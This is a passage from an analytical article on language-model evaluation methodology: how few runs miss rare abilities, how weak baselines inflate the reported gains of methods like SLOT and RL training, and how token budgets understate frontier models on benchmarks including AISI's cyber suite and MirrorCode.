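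SLOT may well help a little, but these tables can't establish how much. At least ten runs with and without it on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, compared question by question, would give a much better estimate.

### Missing what a model rarely does

Running a model only a few times can also hide an ability. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, five independent attempts will all fail 77% of the time (0.95^5). Three attempts, the number Artificial Analysis uses on Terminal-Bench, will all fail 86% of the time, and the ten that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend will still all fail 60% of the time.

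The average score doesn't have this problem. If a benchmark has many tasks that the model solves 5% of the time, the average over five runs will correctly be about 5%, because the few tasks the model happens to solve offset the ones it fails. A list of tasks that the model "cannot do" is much less reliable. Out of 20 tasks with a 5% success rate, about 15 will appear impossible after five attempts at each.

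If a model fails a task five times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, since a model with that rate would fail all five attempts 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 failures in a row, and to rule out 1% takes 299. Even a 5% success rate matters, because someone who can make 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs may therefore be far too few to conclude that a model can't do a task, even if they are plenty for comparing two average scores.

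## When does a gain only repair a badly run baseline?

With SLOT, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 57.54% to 66.19%, which is 114 more correct answers out of 1,319. The standard error with that many questions is about 1.4 points, so the gain is more than six standard errors and too large to be luck. But a significance test only shows that the two setups give different scores. SLOT may have made the model better at arithmetic, or it may have made up for a poor prompt, a strict answer parser (the program that finds the final answer in the text), unsuitable sampling settings or a token limit that cut answers short.

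### SLOT's baseline and Qwen's own figure

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B a GSM8K score of 85.4%, which is 28 points above SLOT's baseline and 19 points above the score with SLOT. Qwen's prompt contained four worked examples, while SLOT's used the tagged template and apparently gave none. Worked examples help Qwen2.5-7B a lot because it is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and the examples show it how to set out the working and where to put the answer. The different prompts mean the comparison is not like for like, but the model could clearly solve far more of these problems than SLOT's baseline suggests.

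How much of the gain is simply learning to follow the format? If the parser accepts only answers in the right format, then

score = f · a

where f is the share of answers the parser can read and a is the accuracy among those. Suppose a is 85.4%, Qwen's figure, both with and without SLOT. Then f would have to be 67% for the baseline and 78% with SLOT, and better formatting would explain the whole gain. *SLOT* doesn't count how many of the new correct answers had previously failed only on format.

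Format can't be the whole explanation, because some of the baseline's wrong answers in the paper are correctly formatted. In one question, ten ducks each need 3.5 pounds of insects a week, and the model has to find how many pounds they need per day in total. The unadapted model writes that it will divide the weekly total by seven, but then gives the weekly total, 35, as its answer. With SLOT, the model answers this question correctly, although it writes a multiplication sign where it needs a division sign. On another question, the unadapted model repeats the same phrase over and over. The tagged template seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning as well as its formatting, and a better prompt might have fixed both.

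SLOT's small gains in other tests also suggest that the prompt matters. The older Qwen-7B, run with Qwen's own setup, gained only about two standard errors on GSM8K. Scores hardly changed on MATH-500, which the SLOT team ran with a different evaluation package. If SLOT improved mathematical reasoning in general, it should have helped there too.

### Low baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

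In their 2025 post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu described the same problem in reinforcement learning research. They examined seven widely shared papers, including ones that reported large gains from random rewards, a single training example or rewarding a model's own confidence. They compared each starting model's reported score with Qwen's published figures or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised results. In most of the papers the reported baseline was much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when run properly.

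Chandak and colleagues list ordinary changes that could produce the same improvement without training: the right answer format, a better parser, the recommended temperature, the same token limit and a few worked examples. They accept that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model without examples to an untrained one with them. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few examples do.

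*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems without checking the answers, using a method called Intuitor that gives higher rewards to text in which the model was more certain of each token. They also trained models with the usual rewards for correct answers. They tested all of these models on GSM8K with a chat-style prompt at temperature 0.

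| Model and training | GSM8K score | Gain over the paper's baseline | Gain over Qwen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Intuitor | 71.1% | +70.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct answers | 74.7% | +74.5 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Intuitor | 79.2% | +11.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct answers | 82.6% | +15.3 | +3.5 |

The untrained 1.5B model scored 0.2%, or two or three correct answers. Zhao and colleagues say that it originally produced repetitive text, so most of its 71-point gain must come from learning to respond sensibly to a chat-style prompt. Qwen Team reports 68.5% for the same model when it is given four worked examples. On MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's original prompt, and their baseline scores were slightly higher than Qwen Team's. Intuitor added only 1.3 points to the 1.5B model's score on this test and 0.2 to the 3B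 model's. These gains may also be small because MMLU-Pro is less similar to the training problems. Intuitor raised the 3B model's score on a programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, but Qwen Team gives no base model score to check the 9.3% against.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. Almost every problem they tried added at least 30 points. One of these problems asks for a wind speed. The untrained model could usually do everything except the final cube root, and in 58% of its attempts it already answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the answer key's 12.8. Training on this problem seems unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics.

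Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement from training on some problems, or on the full dataset, may come from fixing the format. Training on other problems, including the one about wind, produces further improvement. Wang and colleagues also used Qwen's own evaluation program, so official software doesn't guarantee a good baseline.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 66.7% for the same untrained model on what appear to be the same 500 problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each. The table compares several methods' results (in per cent) with that figure.

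| Study | Untrained or unadapted | With the method | Difference from 66.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues (TTRL) | 32.7 | 73.0 | +6.3 |
| Wang and colleagues (one example) | 36.0 | 73.6 | +6.9 |
| Kang and colleagues (tuned vectors) | 39.4 | 68.4 | +1.7 |
| *SLOT* | 43.0 | 43.0 | −23.7 |

The baselines are 24 to 34 points below the score Tu and colleagues report for the same weights. Most of the large gains are therefore within the range the model can reach without training or adaptation. SLOT didn't recover any of this lost performance, so it doesn't reliably repair a weak baseline.

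### Would the trained models have improved too?

When Chandak and colleagues shared their post on a discussion forum, a commenter pointed out that they had compared old scores for trained models with higher scores for untrained ones, without rerunning the trained models under the better protocol. If that protocol raised both sets of scores by 15 points, the gains from training would be as large as before.

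The disagreement centred on *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers. Its team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and reported MATH-500 gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 with correct ones. The paper's baseline was about 49%, while Chandak and colleagues used 64.3%. If a better protocol raises only the untrained model's score, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 13 or 14.

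Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should rerun all the models in one setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They noted that other groups had also measured about 64% for the untrained model. Their main point was that if different settings can raise the score, a higher score after training isn't evidence of better reasoning. The commenter had first read the post as saying that the papers were probably wrong, but came to see it as saying that they gave too little evidence for their conclusions. That reading seems right. (Wang and colleagues state that their model is open, so other researchers can run this test on it.)

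Whether a trained model also benefits from a better protocol depends on what the protocol fixes. If training has already taught the model to use the right format, a more forgiving parser can't add much. But if a token limit cuts off answers from both the trained model and the baseline, raising the limit may help both.

Tu and colleagues' results make an equal 15-point rise unlikely. Such a rise would take the *Spurious Rewards* models to about 85% with random rewards and 93% with correct ones. In their setup, Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the model, which has had far more training, scores only 83.2%. They also list Oat-Zero, made from the same base model by ordinary reinforcement learning, at 79.2%, which is 11.5 points above the base model's 67.7%. That is close to what would remain of the 28.8-point gain if only the baseline improved. Oat-Zero used a different training recipe,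 and its scores look like they come from single runs, because each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning did improve the model, but by much less than the original comparison implied.

### Rerunning models under one protocol

Tu and colleagues evaluated about forty models with the same kind of prompt, the same answer checker and 32 attempts per question, which took about 3,500 hours of processor time. They argue that researchers often give a trained model more samples than its baseline, for example by comparing pass@k with pass@1, so part of the gain comes from extra search.

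The table shows their AIME 2024 results for four models that different teams made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The original model scored 31.2% in the same setup.

| Model | Developers' figure | Tu and colleagues' figure | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | +0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | +7.4 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (version 1) | 48.1% | 45.6% | +14.5 |

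The gains of Open-RS3 and STILL-3 disappear, while those of DeepScaleR and Nemotron remain large. STILL-3's six-point lead in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest had looked likely to be real, but this result casts doubt on it. Nemotron's scores in the new setup differed from its developers' figures in both directions, with 6.4 points more on AMC and 8.7 points less on Minerva, another mathematics test.

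Tu and colleagues caution that some of the published figures use different metrics, so the gaps reflect differences in both scoring and sampling. They treat the comparison as evidence that scores are sensitive to the evaluation setup. Luck and the selection of good runs may also account for some of the gaps.

### When surprising gains hold up

A poor baseline is one reason why random or inaccurate rewards may seem to work. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose another, which is that such rewards work when the model can already do the task fairly well. They call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k before training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic. The table gives Qwen's scores, in per cent, on MATH-500, SynLogic (synthetic logic puzzles) and Operation (questions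 designed to need little prior knowledge).

| Reward during training | MATH-500 | SynLogic | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 27.2 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 42.6 | 82.4 |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 69.4 | 2.8 | 56.4 |
| Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 53.6 |
| Right format only | 55.3 | 1.5 | 37.2 |

Rewarding only the format gives almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers on MATH-500 (14.5 of 30.2 points), but no gain on SynLogic, where only correct rewards help much. TTRL adds 21.3 points on MATH-500 and 28.4 on Operation, but only 0.3 on SynLogic. Wu and colleagues conclude that methods with weak or missing rewards mostly bring out abilities a model already has, whereas training with correct answers can also teach it unfamiliar tasks.

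Contamination could also explain why Qwen gains so much on mathematics, if it saw the test questions during its original training. Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems, but none from the newer AIME 2025. This suggests that it had memorised many of the older problems, and further training may make it better at recalling them. Wu and colleagues agree that contamination is a concern, but argue that these gains can occur without it. On Operation, neither of their models could complete any truncated question word for word, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8.

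However, Wu and colleagues' own baselines may be too low. Their Qwen2.5-7B model scored 45.2% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, before further training and 62.7% after training with correct answers. Qwen Team reports 70.4% for the model without this training when given three worked examples. Llama's score on MATH-500 rose from 32.5% to 38.6% after training, but Qwen Team lists 51.9% for the same untrained model on the full MATH test.

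Pass@k also doesn't distinguish a model that needs many attempts to find a solution from one that rarely writes its answer in a readable format. If a model always solves a problem but uses a readable format only 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 97%. By Wu and colleagues' measure, this model would be well aligned with the task, and almost any training that improved its formatting would produce a large gain.

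### Exposing a weak baseline

Researchers can catch many of these problems by comparing their baseline with the developer's published score before they test a new method. They should use the developer's recommended prompt, temperature and number of worked examples, and look for the cause of any large gap. Sampling luck could explain a two-point gap on GSM8K, but not a 28-point gap. Published scores can also be wrong or inflated, so an independent measurement is a useful second check. If the new method needs a special prompt, researchers should report the baseline with both that prompt and the standard one.

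Both systems also need the same number of attempts and the same token limit, but an equal limit can still favour one of them. In Tu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated a median of 16,363 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 9,780 for DeepScaleR. A limit of 16,000 would cut off more than half of the base model's answers, which could give DeepScaleR an advantage because its answers are shorter. Further training can also produce longer answers. In thinking mode, Polaris-4B-Preview scores 79.9% and its base model, Qwen3-4B, scores 72.4%, but Polaris's median answer is almost twice as long. Reporting the share of cut-off answers at several limits would show whether a gain depends on the limit.

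Evaluators need to count format errors separately. They can sort each system's failures into wrong answers, answers the parser couldn't read, and answers that hit the token limit. A person or a parser that accepts more formats can then check whether the unreadable answers are correct. Accuracy on the readable answers alone isn't enough, because the questions that produced them may be easier than the rest.

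Tu and colleagues deal with this by comparing accuracy only on questions that both models answered. On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no extractable answer to 2,492 questions, while a reasoning model of the same size left only 63 unanswered. On the questions that both answered, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Some of the missing answers may have been refusals, which can be better than wrong answers.

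Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the trained models and their output on every question. With those records for SLOT, anyone could check how the baseline had failed on each GSM8K question that SLOT newly got right. If the baseline had usually found the right number but put it outside the answer tags, most of the gain would be a formatting repair. If it had usually made arithmetic mistakes, the next step would be to test whether it gets the same questions right when given four worked examples.

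## Do fixed compute budgets understate what frontier models can do?

A baseline can also be too low because the evaluator stopped the model too soon. Agents that write software or work through cyber exercises can keep going for hours, and evaluators usually cap their tokens, turns, time or spending to keep tests affordable. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a large study of what models can do beyond these caps. They raised the caps on seven benchmarks and recorded how many tokens each model had used when it first got a task right.

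### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The main experiment covered three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), dating from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task on five benchmarks, which were FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench Hard. The experiment excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model could solve them by guessing repeatedly. HealthBench Hard is a set of medical conversations that a judge model marks against doctors' criteria.

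The paper also uses earlier AISI results on two cyber benchmarks, with five attempts per task. Ten models took a suite of 71 short tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models took The Last Ones, a single 32-step exercise, with up to 100 million tokens.

The main experiment used the same simple scaffold throughout. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote. This technique, called context compaction, lets an attempt run far beyond the model's normal limit.

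The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each one, it was asked to refine the answer or try something quite different. In half of the attempts, the model got no feedback, only a note that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it got oracle feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). With oracle feedback, a fully correct answer ended the attempt. Attempts also ended when the tokens ran out or when a judge model found that the last three or more submissions were equivalent.

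McFadyen and colleagues ran every attempt with the full budget and then calculated what a smaller budget would have given. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong marking,

score(t) = share of attempts with a correct submission within the first t tokens

To find the usual budgets, they reviewed 61 published sources, 42 of which gave no token limit. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, they had to convert time and turn limits into tokens, using the pace of their own runs. The table shows the average gain across the six models. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

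| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
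| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

### How much the usual budgets miss

Terminal-Bench scores rose only 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, but that is just a 37% increase in tokens, so the gain is nearly as steep as the one on FrontierMath. The 7.3 million starting point corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows only 15 minutes. By contrast, scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench had flattened.

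AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post on the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This figure looks much larger, almost certainly because it is a relative increase and not 25 percentage points. The post gives a corresponding figure of 22% for mathematics and academic questions, while McFadyen and colleagues found gains of just under 12 points on those benchmarks over ranges at least as wide. On FrontierMath, a 12-point gain is a 23% increase, from about 51% to 62.5%. On the software benchmarks, where the models averaged about 66% with the full budgets, a 25% increase would be about 13 points.

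The two comparisons also start from different budgets. Most of those 13 points must come below 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and below 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, the budgets at which McFadyen and colleagues start their comparison. An evaluator who stops software agents at 1 million tokens therefore misses a large gain, but raising the limit beyond 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro adds almost nothing.

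The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems. The average gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems per model, and gains varied widely between models. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example, a score on twelve problems has a standard error of about 8 points, no matter how many times each problem is run. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

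McFadyen and colleagues may also have underestimated scores for small budgets, which would make the gains look too large. They took these scores partway through longer runs. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) points out that such a score isn't the same as one from a run with a smaller budget, because a person or agent who knows that time is short will work differently. A model that knew it had 1 million tokens might skip some checks and submit earlier. METR notes that the size of this effect is unclear.

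### What resubmission adds

Letting a model submit again raised the score on all five main benchmarks. The table shows the increase from the first submission to the highest cumulative score, and how many submissions it took to get 90% of that increase.

| Benchmark | Points added, no feedback | Points added, oracle feedback | Submissions needed, no feedback | Submissions needed, oracle feedback |
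|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |

Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, but McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback less realistic for open-ended expert questions than for programs and formal proofs.

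The scores without feedback are also generous, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In ordinary use, nobody would know which submission to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting only the last submission didn't lower scores, because models tended to keep a correct solution once they had found one. Counting only the first must have lowered them, since resubmission without feedback added 12.7 points on that benchmark. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best submission.

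Part of the HealthBench gain from resubmission may also come from errors by the judge model. McFadyen and colleagues compared their judge with two stronger models and found that its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. They argue that the errors cancel because they go equally in both directions. That holds for an average, but the study credits each attempt with its highest-scoring submission. If three equally good answers had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 0.20 too high on average. The judge probably makes similar errors on similar answers, so the true inflation should be smaller.

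### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens per task can use them all in one attempt or split them among ten independent attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options using their recorded runs. For the ten attempts, the table gives pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | One attempt with the full budget | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
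|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget across several attempts works well when each attempt is short. A model can answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam with a few thousand tokens, and starting again may lead it to a different idea. But a programming agent has to read the code, make a change and test it, so a tenth of a small budget may not be enough to finish one attempt.

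A single long attempt probably uses fewer tokens than several separate attempts, even when both have the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and only 2% ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit tenfold changes nothing for an attempt that ends by repetition, whereas ten separate attempts can each use their share. Some of the advantage of splitting the budget therefore comes from using tokens that a single attempt would have left unused.

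On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Newer models seem better at noticing a dead end and starting again within the same attempt. The pattern is only a tendency, because the data cover six models and, on FrontierMath, twelve problems.

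More computation may still help after the score from a single attempt stops rising. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, observes that one AI attempt typically plateaus over time, but that a scaffold can keep raising the score by starting more short attempts. This requires a way to pick the best attempt.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher than an older one for several reasons. It may solve tasks that the older model never solved, solve the same tasks more often, or solve them with fewer tokens and so finish more of them before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

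- Reach is the share of tasks that a model "unlocks" by solving them in at least two attempts.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks it has unlocked.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve an unlocked task.

They then estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty.

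| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens needed, compared with the oldest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Cyber suite (71 tasks) | +49 | +22 | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | +15 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 | no clear change | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 81% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. The results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam clearly support this, but efficiency also improved greatly on the cyber suite, where the newest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. That comparison could be misleading because newer models also unlock harder tasks. When the team repeated it on the 27 cyber tasks that every model had unlocked, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens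 as the oldest.

The three measures also overlap. With five attempts per task, a model that solves a task half the time will unlock it in 81% of tests, while a model that solves it a tenth of the time will unlock it in only 8%. Better reliability therefore raises measured reach. Better efficiency does too, because a model that needs fewer tokens will finish more tasks before the cap.

AISI's July post goes further and says that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones did. The benchmark results only partly support this. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose once the model had begun to solve tasks. Scores rose clearly faster for newer models on the cyber suite, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little or no such trend on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

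According to the same post, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. If two models each solve a task half the time and get five attempts each, there is a 38% chance that the newer one will succeed fewer times. Other reversals may be real, and an average score would hide them.

### Late successes on cyber tasks

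AISI had first seen signs in its cyber tests that its budgets were too small. In March 2026 it published results with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that until late 2025, larger budgets seldom changed the results much, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. But models released in November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

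AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its own tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on a separate set. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, or about five percentage points per doubling.

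Under a rule like this, each further point costs more than the last, but AISI paid only about $10 per attempt on average at the 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. Most of the expense came from running many tasks several times.

AISI says it ran enough attempts to show the effect but too few to measure success rates precisely. It also can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which used context compaction. Since older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, the models must account for part of the improvement.

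### Time horizons depend on the budget

A time horizon describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators fit a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the time each task takes a person. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their horizons on its cyber suite. In February 2026, it calculated from runs with this limit that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In July, it compared the results with those at 50 million tokens. The frontier horizon was roughly 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the larger budget.

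The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the smaller budget. If horizons had doubled every four months, for example, they would now double every two and a half.

The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. For most of the suite, AISI relies on experts' guesses of task length. AISI also reports in the May post that it can't calculate a horizon without the 2.5-million-token cap because models succeed too often. The July estimate uses a statistical penalty to keep the curve within reasonable bounds when a model hardly ever fails, so the result depends partly on that penalty. METR regards its own measurements above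 16 hours as unreliable for a similar reason. The data support a severalfold rise much better than any exact number of hours.

Horizons from different groups are also hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that put the cyber horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. The study used a budget of 2 million tokens, close to AISI's usual limit, but measured the horizon at a 50% success rate instead of 80%, which makes the horizon longer.

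### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the cheapest successful attempt by any model on each one. The number of tokens grew with the time a person would need, roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)^b

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

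Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, and token use grows with task length raised to the power b. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, even a highly capable model would run out on tasks longer than about 2.5 hours if b is 1, or 3.7 hours if b is 0.7. Shorter tasks would be unaffected. The cap therefore prevents successes on the longer tasks, which determine the time horizon. On The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

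Running out of tokens can't be the only reason attempts failed, though. By the same formula, a budget 20 times as large should allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but AISI's estimated horizons rose only six- or sevenfold. The lack of very long tasks in the suite may have held those estimates down.

The strongest models don't always fit the pattern either. In May, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. How long a task takes humans is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, and AISI expects the number of tokens needed to change as models improve.

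### Weeks of programming in one attempt

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, gives models far larger budgets. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original program, and check its own version against some of the tests. On average, about a third of the tests stay hidden until the end, so the model can't pass by memorising the expected outputs. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

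Most software benchmarks spend about $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. One attempt on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The new program failed under the benchmark's rule because it passed only 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but Epoch AI considers it near-perfect.

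The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark came out, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The benchmark's makers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. A budget of a few dollars would have hidden much of this difference if it had stopped both generations of models before they could finish.

A large budget can reflect a large task rather than a wasteful model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons spending per task has grown. Models now take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may also spend more relative to what a person would cost. The gotree attempt's cost seems to reflect the first reason. Assuming a 40-hour work week, $251 comes to between 37 cents and about $3 per hour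 of human work replaced.

MirrorCode is limited as evidence about budgets. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they did show signs of having memorised, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped. The benchmark's budget has also changed. The original paper allowed 1 billion tokens for most programs and set no time limit, while the public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but stops runs after seven days. The 19-day attempt would have exceeded the leaderboard's time limit, and Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

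### Where scores stop rising

Some tests give nearly the same score at any reasonable budget. On HealthBench, all six models gained almost nothing after the first 16,000 tokens, which were 0.2% of the budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Without tools, a model that doesn't know a medical fact can't discover it by thinking for longer.

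METR's results on software tasks point the same way. In its original paper on time horizons, by Kwa, West and others, METR says it gave models enough tokens for their success rate to plateau. AISI acknowledged in March that METR's findings suggest the steady gains from large budgets may not extend to all software tasks. In such cases, a score at one reasonable budget is enough, as METR says in its note on metrics.

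Whether a curve has flattened also depends on the definition of flat. McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By that standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cyber suite at 50 million. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six had flattened before 5 million. But nearly all of those attempts ended when the model began to repeat itself, so a scaffold that got it to try new ideas might have raised the score further.

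The curves also can't show when extra compute makes answers worse. Once a model has submitted a correct answer, the attempt counts as solved at every larger budget. The score therefore never falls, even when models later abandon correct answers, as they did on HealthBench. If a user would receive only the final answer, a score based on that answer may peak and then decline as the budget grows.

### Beyond the compute used in training

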